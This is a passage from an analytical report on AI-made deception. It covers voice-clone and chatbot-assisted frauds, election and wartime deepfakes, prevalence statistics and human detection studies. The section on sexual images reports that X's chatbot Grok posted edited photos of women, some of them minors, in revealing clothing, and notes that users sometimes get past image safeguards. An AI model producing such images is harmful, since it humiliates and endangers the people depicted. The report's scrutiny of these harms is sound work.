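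A "mentor" urged each man to complete increasingly expensive tasks, such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit. Finally, the staff invented a fee to extract one last large payment, which they called the "kill", and blocked him. In one letter, they demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but it is closer to $1,200.

The second operation targeted people whom other scammers had already defrauded. It advertised at least six fake law firms that promised to recover lost money, and it impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's internet crime unit. The scammers told victims to expect no charge until they had their money back, then demanded a 15% "service fee" or a deposit in advance. They used ChatGPT to make fake bar association cards and confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from seeking help elsewhere. Most often, they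 used it to translate messages and to make replies sound as if an American or a lawyer had written them.

Judging by the scammers' own messages, the dating scam took in thousands of dollars a day and the fake lawyers took thousands from individual victims. OpenAI could not verify either figure because it could see only what the scammers typed, not the victims' bank accounts. In the Arup case, by contrast, the loss is certain, but investigators had to infer the use of AI.

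### Sexual images

Sexual deepfakes can do harm without deceiving anyone. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the results publicly, and some of the pictures showed minors. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and X restricted the function. The request usually appeared directly above the picture, so anyone who saw the exchange knew the picture was fake. But the women had not agreed to the pictures, and strangers, colleagues and relatives could see them.

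Fraud harms people only if someone believes the deception. The Arup employee would not have transferred the money if he had known that the meeting was fake. A fake sexual image can humiliate or intimidate its subject even if viewers know it is fake, so software that correctly labels it as synthetic doesn't prevent this harm. Bengio and colleagues make this point about child sexual abuse material. They also report that abusive partners use sexual deepfakes, and that pupils have used "nudify" apps to make and share pornographic images of mostly female classmates. A label can still help a victim whose employer or family believes the image, or who is being blackmailed by someone threatening to pass it off as real.

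Prevention therefore has to start earlier, by limiting what the tools will produce. Many image services have safeguards against such requests, but users sometimes get past them or find a tool without any. Bengio and colleagues consider it promising to filter sexual material out of training data.

### What the criminals did by hand, and what stopped them

The frauds on companies needed much human work. Someone had to find an employee with the authority to pay, learn who the boss was and invent a believable deal. Someone also had to launder the money, which voice models do not do. In the American case, the money went to accounts in nine countries before the group converted it into cryptocurrency. One defendant, whom prosecutors accuse of laundering it, allegedly boasted of laundering more than $400 million in three years.

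Voice cloning also helps only when the listener knows the voice. An accountant may recognise the chief executive's voice but has probably never heard the outside lawyer speak, so anyone with a suitable accent and a script can impersonate the lawyer. Even the Klub Romantis operation, which used a chatbot for first contact, had separate departments for finding leads, receiving them and supervising the staff.

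The fraudsters also tried to keep victims from talking to anyone else. The Arup message concerned a secret transaction, the American group sent nondisclosure agreements, and the fake law firms drew up confidentiality agreements. A single conversation with the right person would have exposed the fraud, but the Arup employee and the man in Kolkata had that conversation only after they had paid.

At the New York investment bank, an employee authorised a transfer of about $2.85 million, but the back office stopped it. Brinsa notes that the indictment does not include a reason for the stop, so it is unclear whether anyone there telephoned the real chief executive. But the back-office staff had not been on the call, and the fraudsters apparently had not tried to persuade them. A month later the Rhode Island bank lost $2.7 million to the same approach.

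Checking a request through a second channel helps only if the victim chooses the channel. Arup's staff heard from the fraudsters by email, WhatsApp, group video and one-to-one video, and each message seemed to confirm the others. The fake lawyer in the American scheme served the same purpose. Calling a number the company already had on file would have been a better check than all of these, and it works equally well against an AI clone, a human mimic or a forged email.

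### Proving that AI was used

Claims that a caller used a cloned voice are often unproven because phone calls are seldom recorded, and the poor sound quality of phone lines makes even recorded voices hard to judge. Better evidence would be cloning software on a suspect's computer, an account with a voice-cloning service or a confession. Investigators can get these only after they find the suspect, which they rarely do in small frauds.

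Victims and journalists may also have reasons to blame AI too readily. Being fooled by advanced technology is less embarrassing than being fooled by a stranger with a good story, and "AI voice clone" makes a better headline than "phone fraud". These motives don't show that any particular attribution is wrong, but they do mean that a confident headline adds little evidence that AI was used. The opposite mistake is also likely, because a victim who never suspects a cloned voice will report an ordinary fraud.

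### Why these cases do not show how common such fraud is

Several of these cases nearly stayed private. Hong Kong police announced the Arup fraud in February 2024 without naming the company, which confirmed its involvement only in May. The Fideuram story came from unnamed sources. Bengio and colleagues cite embarrassment and fear of further harm as reasons for victims to keep quiet. The press also prefers cases that involve large sums, famous names or something new.

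Official records have gaps too. Hong Kong police started separate statistics on deepfake fraud in 2023 and had recorded three cases by the end of May 2024. In one, a gang used face swaps to apply for loans. In another, an imitation of the Arup fraud cost a trading company nearly HK$4 million. In the first 11 months of 2023, the force received 31,843 reports of technology crime of all kinds. Deepfake fraud may have been that rare, or officers may have recognised only the most obvious examples.

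Failed attempts are even less visible, though the American indictment allows a rough estimate for one group. The six victims it describes lost an average of $5.3 million each. If the others lost similar amounts, about 24 companies lost the total of $129 million. The group allegedly targeted thousands, so perhaps one in a hundred or fewer paid. The proportion would be higher if prosecutors chose to describe the largest losses. It also covers every approach by the group, including unanswered emails, so it doesn't measure how often employees who heard the cloned voice believed it.

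## Documented cases in elections, wars and breaking news

Outsiders can often establish when a political fake appeared, roughly how many views it got and how soon someone exposed it. Evidence of how it affected the people who saw it is much rarer, because ballots are secret and soldiers' morale usually goes unrecorded.

### A surrender and an explosion

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers took over the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24. They displayed messages, supposedly from President Zelensky, that urged Ukrainians to stop fighting and give up their weapons. A deepfake video of Zelensky with much the same message circulated that day. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) traces one copy to a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel, which shared it two hours after the file was created. Users of the Russian social network VKontakte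 then spread both the video and the ticker messages.

Zelensky quickly denied the surrender, and Ukrainians mocked the fake video's poor picture and sound. Their government had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear, which probably helped. Some commenters in Russia suggested that Zelensky had posted the video himself in desperation and then changed his mind. There is no record of a Ukrainian unit laying down its arms because of the video.

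In the next widely reported case, on the morning of 22 May 2023, Twitter users shared a still image of black smoke beside a building that they said was the Pentagon. One account posed as a Bloomberg news feed and had a blue tick, which by then anyone could buy. The Russian broadcaster RT repeated the claim. The image was not very good, with a fence in the foreground that merged into the crowd barriers. The local fire department soon announced that there had been no explosion.

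The S&P 500 index of American shares fell by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes. Share prices often move that much for no obvious reason, so the evidence for a link is that the dip and the recovery coincided with the rumour and its denial. Some of the sellers may have been trading programs that react to headlines, which would have responded to the words "explosion" and "Pentagon" whether the picture was synthetic, old or missing.

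### Did a fake decide Slovakia's election?

Two days before Slovakia's election on 30 September 2023, an audio recording of about two minutes began to spread on Facebook and Telegram. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss how to rig the election, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both immediately denied that the conversation took place, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. But the recording had appeared during the legally required pre-election silence, when media and politicians were supposed to refrain from campaigning. At the time, Facebook's rule against manipulated media covered only video.

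Šimečka's party lost to Smer, the party of former prime minister Robert Fico, who returned to power and ended Slovakia's military aid to Ukraine. Commentators abroad soon called this the first election swung by a deepfake. For that to be true, the recording must have reached people before they voted and changed enough votes to account for Smer's lead and alter who formed the government.

Smer won 22.9% of the vote and Progressive Slovakia 18.0%, a gap of about 148,000 votes. If the recording decided the result by making people switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, about 74,000 would have had to do so, or one in eight of Progressive Slovakia's would-be voters. Such switching is unlikely because the two parties disagreed about almost everything. Disappointed supporters would more plausibly have stayed at home or chosen another liberal party, in which case the recording would have had to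 drive away about 148,000 of them, more than a fifth of the party's supporters, in two days.

No published survey shows how many voters heard the recording before they voted, or how many believed it. The argument for a large effect relies mainly on polls taken shortly before the vote, which had the two parties close together. But broadcasters' exit polls, which surveyed people who had already voted and so had already had their chance to hear the fake, put Progressive Slovakia slightly ahead and misjudged the gap between the parties by about six points. If pollsters could be that wrong about votes already cast, a smaller difference between the earlier polls and the result is no evidence of a last-minute swing.

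It is also unclear whether a few more seats for Šimečka would have changed who governed. Fico's coalition government depended on Hlas, the third-placed party, led by Peter Pellegrini. Pellegrini could have given Progressive Slovakia and its likely partners a majority even after Smer's victory, but he chose Fico.

Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* in 2024 that the attention to the deepfake obscured older causes. Trust in Slovak institutions was low, and prominent politicians had been spreading falsehoods for years without AI. The recording may still have lost Šimečka some votes, but no one has documented an effect nearly large enough to have decided the election.

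### A false Biden in New Hampshire and a false bulletin in Ireland

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told Democrats to save their vote for November, falsely implying that they couldn't vote in both elections. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. State investigators announced the next day that the voice appeared to be artificial. They estimated that 5,000 to 25,000 calls had gone out.

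Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, arranged the calls. He had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to produce the recording. Kramer said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI, and Phillips' campaign said it had known nothing about the calls.

In September 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, fined Kramer $6 million. The fine was for falsifying the caller ID, so the same calls could have led to the same fine if a human impressionist had voiced them. Soon after the calls, the regulator had also ruled that existing limits on robocalls with artificial voices apply to AI-generated ones. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His defence argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic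 Party had refused to recognise it.

Biden won with about 64% of the vote, although supporters had to write in his name. A few thousand calls could not have changed that result. They may have kept some people at home, but nobody could detect a loss of a few hundred votes in the turnout figures.

A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin on Facebook showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. The video imitated a bulletin by the public broadcaster RTÉ, with synthetic versions of its journalists. Connolly replied that she was still a candidate, and Meta removed the video. She won with about 63% of the vote.

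### Lawmakers and soldiers

In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels distributed deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers who appeared to call for surrender and peace talks, much as the Zelensky video had. NewsGuard, which tracks false claims online, counted about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). The article suggests that the videos were meant to weaken Ukrainian support for the war. This is somewhat doubtful, because the Ukrainians who would need persuading probably don't follow pro-Kremlin channels. The videos would, however, reassure a Russian audience that Ukraine was about to give in.

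An earlier fake of the Ukrainian official Rostyslav Shurma had the same theme but was much cruder. Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, noted that the face and voice were out of sync and that Russian phrases kept appearing in the Ukrainian speech.

Other videos show people who are invented, or at least unnamed. Kyiv Post's *Russian AI Deepfakes Posing as Polish Soldiers Rack Up 300,000 Views* (2026) describes a Kremlin-linked campaign against Ukraine. Polish experts recognised it by its mistranslated scripts and incorrect uniforms, errors that viewers outside Poland would be unlikely to notice.

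Fakes of unnamed people can also last a long time. One video shows a sobbing 23-year-old who says he is a Ukrainian conscript and does not want to die. It had been online since 2025, and people were still sharing it as real when a Lead Stories *Fact Check* (2026) examined it on 31 August 2026. The fact-checkers concluded that AI had created the man, most likely from the likeness of a streamer based in Russia. Real conscripts in Ukraine have also been afraid, which made the scene plausible. Since the soldier has no name, no family, unit or office could promptly deny it.

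Direct evidence that anyone believed a wartime fake is scarce, but one example comes from the Russian parliament. In a fabricated message, Donald Trump told Vladimir Putin to make peace or die. VOA's *Trump's 'make peace or die' message to Putin is deepfake* reports that Andrey Isayev, a member of the State Duma, publicly complained that Trump had threatened the Russian president "rather rudely". His complaint does not show how many other people believed the message.

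### The accusation against James Talarico

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting opened in Texas, an X account in the name of Zyon Lewis posted two videos. The man in them accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of sexually assaulting him in 2012 at the San Antonio school where Talarico had taught. A Lead Stories reporter phoned the real Zyon Lewis the next day (*Fact Check*, 2026). Lewis had been Talarico's pupil, but he was not the man in the videos. He said Talarico was a great teacher who had never abused him, and he thought someone had taken pictures from his Facebook page.

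The fact-checkers also noticed a monotonous voice, lip movements that didn't quite match the words and a body that hardly moved. A detector rated both videos more than 99% likely to be AI-generated. The telephone call was better evidence because it showed that the accusation was false as well as that the video was fake.

By then the videos had spread widely. *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (YAC News, 2026) reports more than 850,000 views within 24 hours, a figure the security company Alethea gave the New York Times. *Covert Russian election interference group targets James Talarico with disinformation campaign* (Koithan, 2026) puts the total at close to a million by 22 October. These figures count views rather than people, and nobody knows how many of the viewers lived in Texas. X removed the original posts and suspended the account, but copies were still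 online a week later, some with hundreds of shares.

Graphika attributed the videos with high confidence to Storm-1516, the Russian operation behind the CopyCop websites, and researchers at Clemson University and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue reached the same conclusion. *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by MPR News, includes part of the evidence. Darren Linvill of Clemson found that accounts that spread the new videos had also spread earlier Storm-1516 fakes. This evidence is circumstantial, since such accounts could also share material from other sources, but the videos also closely resembled the operation's earlier work.

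In October 2024, Storm-1516 had released a video in which a supposed former pupil made the same kind of accusation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president. The video used the identity of a real former student, Matthew Metro, and reportedly reached millions. Early reports called it a deepfake, but later analysis found that it was a "cheap fake", a human impersonation made without AI, according to the AI Incident Database. The operation therefore told nearly the same story once with an impostor and once with a generated face, and the version without AI seems to have had the larger audience. That may be because a candidate for vice president attracts more attention than one for the Senate, but the comparison gives no sign that AI helped the false claim reach more people.

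*Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026) reports that Talarico won on 3 November and became the first Democrat elected to the Senate from Texas since 1988. Neither his victory nor Šimečka's defeat shows whether the videos or the Slovak recording affected the vote, since Talarico might have won by more without the videos. Some Texans voted in the hours between the posts and the phone call to Lewis, so a later correction could not have changed their ballots.

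The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee had already run an advert in which a deepfake of Talarico read out posts he had written years before, with the words "AI-generated" on screen. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* points out that he never filmed any such video. The advert misled viewers less than the Russian videos did, because the posts were real and the video was labelled. But someone who missed the label would have thought Talarico was still proudly repeating those words to a camera.

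Storm-1516 was also active in Europe. The OECD's *AI-Driven Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets French Presidential Candidate* (2026) lists deepfakes, manipulated voices and fake media reports about Raphaël Glucksmann, a contender in France's 2027 presidential election, and his partner, the journalist Léa Salamé. These appeared by August 2026, many months before the vote, which leaves the targets plenty of time to respond but also lets the accusations become familiar.

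### Which fakes are hard to rebut

The table compares the main cases. "Effect" means only what somebody has actually observed.

| Case | Medium | Timing | Reported reach | First rebuttal | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelensky surrenders, 2022 | Video | Third week of the invasion | No reliable total | Same day | Ridicule in Ukraine |
| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | Image | During trading hours | No reliable total | Same morning | Share prices dipped for minutes |
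| Šimečka and Tódová, 2023 | Audio | Two days before the vote | No reliable total | At once, by the accused | None measured |
| Biden robocall, 2024 | Audio | Two days before the vote | 5,000–25,000 calls | Next day | None measured |
| Connolly withdraws, 2025 | Video | Days before the vote | No reliable total | Within a day or so | None measured |
| Ukrainian lawmakers, 2026 | Video | During the war | 130,000 views | Within two weeks | None measured |
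| Talarico accused, 2026 | Video | Second day of early voting | About a million views | Next day | None measured |

Most of the rebuttals came quickly, but they were not equally convincing. Connolly could refute the false claim that she had withdrawn by continuing her campaign. Anyone near the Pentagon could see that nothing had exploded. Šimečka had a much harder task because he had to show that a private conversation never happened. There was no original recording to compare with the fake, and the only people who could deny the conversation were the two it implicated. Lewis's denial was more credible because he was the supposed victim and had no obvious reason to protect Talarico.

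Fake audio is harder to detect than fake video. In a video, the lips, hands, lighting or background can expose a mistake or let someone identify the place. A sound recording of two people in a room contains only the voices and some noise, and listeners expect a secret recording to sound bad. Experts may need days to reach a firm conclusion about such a clip. Until then, the public has only the politician's denial to go on, and politicians also deny genuine recordings.

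Deceptive phone calls are harder to correct than online posts. A platform can delete a post or attach a warning, and other users can reply to it. Voters who received the Biden call had no replies to read, and the state's warning reached them only if they followed the news before voting.

A late release leaves less time for all this, but it also has disadvantages for the forger. Many people have already decided or, where early voting exists, already voted, and the fake has only a day or two to spread. The ideal moment for a deceiver is late enough that the fake can't be corrected in time, but early enough to reach people who are still undecided. In several of these cases, the correction took less than a day.

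### The same lie without AI

Much of this deception would have worked about as well with older methods. The Ukraine 24 ticker carried the false news of Zelensky's surrender in plain text, and Storm-1516 used an impostor against Walz. In October 2026 a fake newscast attacked another Democratic candidate for the Senate, Sherrod Brown of Ohio, using pictures of his former staff. One former staff member, Haya Akbik, told the Associated Press that the claims attributed to her were invented. According to MPR News, Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, thought AI had probably played some part but called the video a "fairly low-tech fake".

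False branding is a common substitute for a convincing fake, since it only requires viewers to trust a logo, which anyone can copy. After Zelensky dismissed his defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, in the summer of 2026, a video with the logo of the Ukrainian news agency Unian cited a Reuters article about a plot by Zelensky to kill Fedorov. *Russian disinformation tests its Ukraine election playbook* (Fornusek, 2026) notes that there was no such article. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, found NewsGuard's logo on a video that circulated before votes in Hungary and Armenia and accused Ukraine of interfering in foreign elections.

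*Фейки с ИИ и старые кадры* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, relays an analysis by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. According to the analysis, the Kremlin used AI-made videos alongside old recordings to try to exaggerate its advances in August.

AI-generated videos and fake opinion polls targeted candidates on all sides before Spain's general election on 29 November 2026, but the most prominent theme was electoral fraud. According to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026), unfounded claims of rigged counts or manipulated voter lists made up a quarter of the disinformation that Spanish fact-checkers debunked. The site Newtral found such claims in one in five of nearly 1,200 TikTok videos about the election. People who are ready to believe that officials falsify the count can be persuaded by a stranger speaking confidently into a phone, without any supporting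 images.

AI probably made the most difference in Slovakia. Without it, Kramer could have hired a Biden impressionist for his robocall, but the Slovak recording would have required two convincing mimics, including one who could imitate a newspaper journalist.

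## How common AI-made deception is: counts and surveys

Nobody has measured what share of all deception involves AI. Instead, researchers count the AI-made items in existing collections, such as fact-checks, flagged posts and fraud complaints. The share ranges from 2% to 33%, depending largely on what the collection includes and who decided which items were AI-made.

### Fact-checks

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded body, collects monthly figures from a network of fact-checking organisations. EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026) covers 1,525 fact-checks from September 2026, of which 235 (15%) concerned content created or manipulated with AI. The share was rising quickly a year earlier. *AI-Generated Disinformation Hits a New Record in October as Information Integrity Crumbles* (EDMO, 2025) reported a record 12% for October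 2025, and new records followed in November and December (EDMO, 2025; EDMO, 2026).

| Month | Fact-checks | On AI content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| November 2025 | 1,486 | 205 | 14% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| February 2026 | 1,253 | 211 | 17% |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |
| April 2026 | 1,644 | 236 | 14% |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

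The February figure comes from EDMO (2026). The March peak, which only equalled January's, coincided with the American and Israeli war on Iran. According to EDMO's *Disinformation About the US–Israel War on Iran* (2026), 39% of that month's fact-checks were about the war. In April the war's share fell to 11%, and the AI share also fell. EDMO's *Orbán's Fall Sends Shockwaves in Disinformation's European Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that the AI share fell because the news was calmer and OpenAI had discontinued its Sora video app.

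However, a crisis does not always raise the AI share. In August, a migration crisis in the Spanish city of Ceuta pushed immigration to about 22% of all fact-checks, but the AI share dropped. The series counts articles rather than fakes, so a video that fact-checkers debunk in six countries can count six times.

ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) put the AI share at 33% of 943 claims from around the world in March 2026, compared with EDMO's 20%. ImageWhisperer uses an AI model to sort the claims, so some of the gap may be classification error. A survey by the Brazilian fact-checkers Lupa, reported by Agência Brasil (2026), found that 81.2% of AI cases dated from January 2024 or later. That figure does not measure how many falsehoods involve AI.

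In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) searched the website of the British fact-checking charity Full Fact for articles that mentioned AI. They found 112 from January 2025 to March 2026, or 24% of everything Full Fact had checked. The same search a year earlier would have given 8%.

These articles include cases where the fact-checkers only suspected AI. They were certain in 33 of the 112 and almost certain in another 13. Counting only the certain cases would reduce the share from 24% to about 7%. The evidence in 68 cases included glitches, such as a soldier with three hands, so a fake without visible mistakes was less likely to be counted. Audio was especially hard to judge because the speaker might have been a skilled impersonator.

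Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues also warn against generalising from fact-checks. Full Fact often drops inconclusive investigations, and it chooses claims that are widely shared or potentially harmful. Even so, the researchers judged that 66 of the 112 items had little or no potential to cause specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed them.

### User notes on X

Users of the social network X can write a Community Note to correct a post they consider misleading. X displays the note once enough raters with differing views find it helpful. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) studied 82,076 posts that had received such a note between January 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model to analyze the notes and found 6,024 posts (7.3%) that at least one note described as AI-generated.

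*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports higher figures, based on notes written up to January 2026. AI-generated content accounted for 16.3% of 66,135 notes about images and 12.8% of 86,131 notes about videos. Real pictures and footage with false captions were far more common, at 60% of the image notes and 76% of the video notes.

The two studies' results differ partly because they used different denominators. Chrysidis and colleagues included notes that raters had not approved, but only those that mentioned an image or video. Drolsbach and colleagues also included posts without media, which are rarely AI-generated. Leaving those out would raise their share from 7.3% to about 9%. Much of the remaining gap probably reflects the later end date of Chrysidis and colleagues' study, since notes about AI content increased sharply after the release of tools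 such as Sora 2. Both results are far above the estimate cited in the *International AI Safety Report* of about 1% of flagged content.

The volunteers who write the notes can overlook AI-generated content or mistake real content for it. Chrysidis and colleagues found that about 40% of notes on AI-generated images did not mention AI at all, so a count based on the wording of notes would miss some of these images. Other contributors linked to answers from X's chatbot, Grok, to support their judgement, but Grok is a poor authority on what is genuine. EDMO reports that it misidentified real footage of a devastated Iranian school.

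In the average month, AI-generated images were 56% more common among the most popular 1% of image posts than in the whole collection. For videos, the figure was 25%. An estimate of how often users see AI-made falsehoods would therefore be higher than an estimate of how often people post them.

### Election inventories

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case on a list that *WIRED* kept during the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Of those 39, some were satire or chatbot errors, and in 19 a campaign seemed to be using AI only to improve its material. They estimated that making each of the other 39 without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. One video on the list turned out to show a hired actor.

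Seventy-eight cases is very few for a year of elections around the world. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that many may be missing, though a list by the German Marshall Fund, which started in September 2023, had only 133. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite evidence that "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing or staging, outnumbered AI fakes seven to one in an American collection and more than 20 to one in Bangladesh. AI's share of the American fakes, about one in eight, is close to what EDMO's fact-checkers found a year later, although they were counting all kinds of falsehoods.

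Reviews of more recent elections mostly give examples instead of counts. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) reports that researchers monitoring the Dutch election of October 2025 found relatively little AI content, but that some deepfake posts got 23 times as much engagement as standard political content. That figure compares some of the most successful deepfakes with ordinary posts, so it doesn't show that AI made them popular. EDMO describes AI fakes in the Hungarian and Slovenian elections of spring 2026 but does not count them. Before Spain's election in November, fact-checkers published percentages for themes such as electoral fraud. This evidence doesn't show whether AI's share of election falsehoods has grown since 2024.

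### Incident databases

The OECD's AI incident monitor automatically searches news articles and groups those about the same event. The rise since 2021 in its monthly reports of AI-generated content is therefore a rise in press coverage, and the database has no denominator to correct for that. News organisations have written much more about all kinds of AI since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a voice fraud that a local paper would have ignored in 2021 could easily have become a story in 2024.

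Press attention can also hide an increase, because editors lose interest once a type of fraud becomes routine. The number of reports may then level off while the number of victims keeps growing. A database that records events also doesn't show their size. It would list the case against the group charged in New York in November 2026 once, although the group allegedly approached thousands of companies.

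One partial correction would be to divide the number of deepfake reports by the number of all news reports about AI. If both numbers tripled, the rise in deepfake reports would probably be due to greater interest in AI generally. The correction would not account for frauds that journalists never hear about.

### Fraud statistics

The FBI counted AI-related cases separately for the first time in its report on online crime in 2025, published in April 2026 (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). PPC Land reports that 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints (2.2%) referred to AI. These complaints accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses (4.3%).

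The average loss in the AI-related complaints was about $40,000, twice as much as in the rest. This doesn't show that AI makes a fraud twice as profitable. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which tend to cause large losses even without AI. AI-related cases made up about 7% of all investment losses and 2% of other losses.

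A complaint counts as AI-related if it refers to AI, so the label depends heavily on what the victim noticed or suspected. iTnews calls the $632 million "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, but a reference to AI doesn't confirm that AI was used. The FBI thinks the figures may be too low, but they could also include fraud committed without AI. Someone who lost money to a bogus "AI trading robot", for example, might well mention AI even if the fraudsters wrote every message by hand.

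AI is not among the ten crime types that the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, ranks by loss. The categories describe the fraud rather than the tools, so a fake request from a chief executive may count as business email compromise whether or not the fraudsters cloned a voice. AI-related losses of $893 million would have ranked sixth, just behind romance fraud, but they are already counted in the other categories.

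The Federal Trade Commission (the American consumer protection agency) and UK Finance (the British banks' trade body) also sort fraud by type, but unlike Hong Kong's police, neither had a separate AI category in its 2024 figures.

### Victim surveys and the 96% claim

Surveys can reach victims who never complained to anyone. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2% said that someone had made synthetic intimate images of them without their consent. In a country with 50 million adults, that share would be 1.1 million people, far more than any list of incidents contains.

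The estimate is sensitive to small errors because 2.2% of 16,000 is only about 350 people. If one respondent in 100 answered "yes" by mistake, through misreading the question or ticking carelessly, that would account for nearly half of the "yes" answers. The estimate could also be too low, because victims can't report images they don't know about.

A much larger figure comes from a report by the Dutch detection company Deeptrace, which counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019 and classified 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. The other 4% amounted to fewer than 600 videos. The count did not include still images or voice clones, and tools that generate whole scenes from a written prompt did not yet exist.

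A later count by the company Security Hero found 95,820 videos in 2023, 98% of them pornographic. It too covered only videos, and the result depends on which websites and channels the company searched. Neither figure describes all deepfakes in 2026, when anyone can generate a fake news clip or an advert with a fake celebrity. The pornographic share has probably fallen, especially under the EU's broad definition of a deepfake, but nobody has repeated the count using that definition. The number of sexual deepfakes may still have grown enormously. Pictures that pupils make with "nudify" apps and share in private chats would not appear in a search of public websites.

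### Why better fakes can lower the count

These counts include only fakes that somebody noticed. Suppose 1,000 AI fakes circulate in one year and fact-checkers recognise 30% of them. The next year there are 2,000, but they are better made and fact-checkers recognise only 10%. The count falls from 300 to 200 even though the number of fakes has doubled.

Percentages have the same problem. If *p* is the true share of falsehoods that involve AI, *a* the chance that checkers catch an AI fake and *b* the chance that they catch any other falsehood, then

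$$\text{observed share}=\frac{p\,a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b}$$

Suppose checkers catch 20% of AI fakes and 50% of other falsehoods. If AI fakes made up 30% of all falsehoods, they would then make up about 15% of those caught, the figure EDMO reported for September. But if glitches make AI fakes easier to catch, so that checkers catch 50% of them and 25% of other falsehoods, a true share of only 8% would also appear as about 15%. The published count is consistent with both cases.

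The chance of catching a fake also changes over time. Full Fact's checkers increasingly rely on SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's tools add to images and video. OpenAI began a similar programme in 2026. Watermarks can raise the number of confirmed cases even if the number of fakes stays the same.

### What a sound estimate would need

A sound estimate would start with a random sample of everything people see on a platform, not just what they flag. Only the platforms have the data to draw such a sample. Researchers would weight each item by its views, since widely seen fakes matter more. They would judge separately whether an item was synthetic and whether it was deceptive, and use the same definitions each time they repeated the study.

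Researchers would also have to correct for mistakes in recognising AI. If a detector flags a share *f* of the sample, the standard correction is

$$\text{true share}=\frac{f-\text{false positive rate}}{\text{detection rate}-\text{false positive rate}}$$

If a detector catches 90% of synthetic items, wrongly flags 5% of real ones and flags 6.7% of a sample, then 2% of the sample is synthetic. If the false positive rate were actually 6%, the synthetic share would be only 0.8%. Researchers would therefore need to know the detector's error rates very precisely for the kind of material in the sample. They could estimate these rates by tracing each item in a random subset back to its original file or the person who made it.

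Phone calls and private messages would require another method. Police or banks could examine any surviving recordings, messages and account records from a few hundred randomly chosen fraud complaints. They would be unable to tell whether AI was used in many cases, but the count would depend less on whether victims had suspected it.

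## Experiments on whether people can recognise AI-made content

Researchers usually show people one picture, recording or text at a time and ask whether it is real or AI-made. Typically, about half the items are fake, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%. In a variant, people see a fake beside a real item and pick the real one, which tends to be easier because they can compare the two.

A single accuracy figure can conceal how people answered. Suppose a woman sees 50 fakes and 50 real photographs and calls all 100 fake. She catches every fake and misjudges every real photograph, so her accuracy is 50%. A study that reported only her results on fakes would give her 100%. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy on fakes and on real items separately. Some also combine the two into a measure of sensitivity:

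$$d'=z(\text{share of fakes called fake})-z(\text{share of real items called fake})$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who labels 84% of fakes and 16% of real items as fake has a $d'$ of about 2. Someone who labels 84% of each as fake has a $d'$ of 0, because she is suspicious but can't tell fakes from real items.

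### The average of 56 papers

Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants.

| Medium | Results pooled | Average accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38–83% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 48–67% |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42–65% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37–66% |
| All | 67 | 55.5% | 49–62% |

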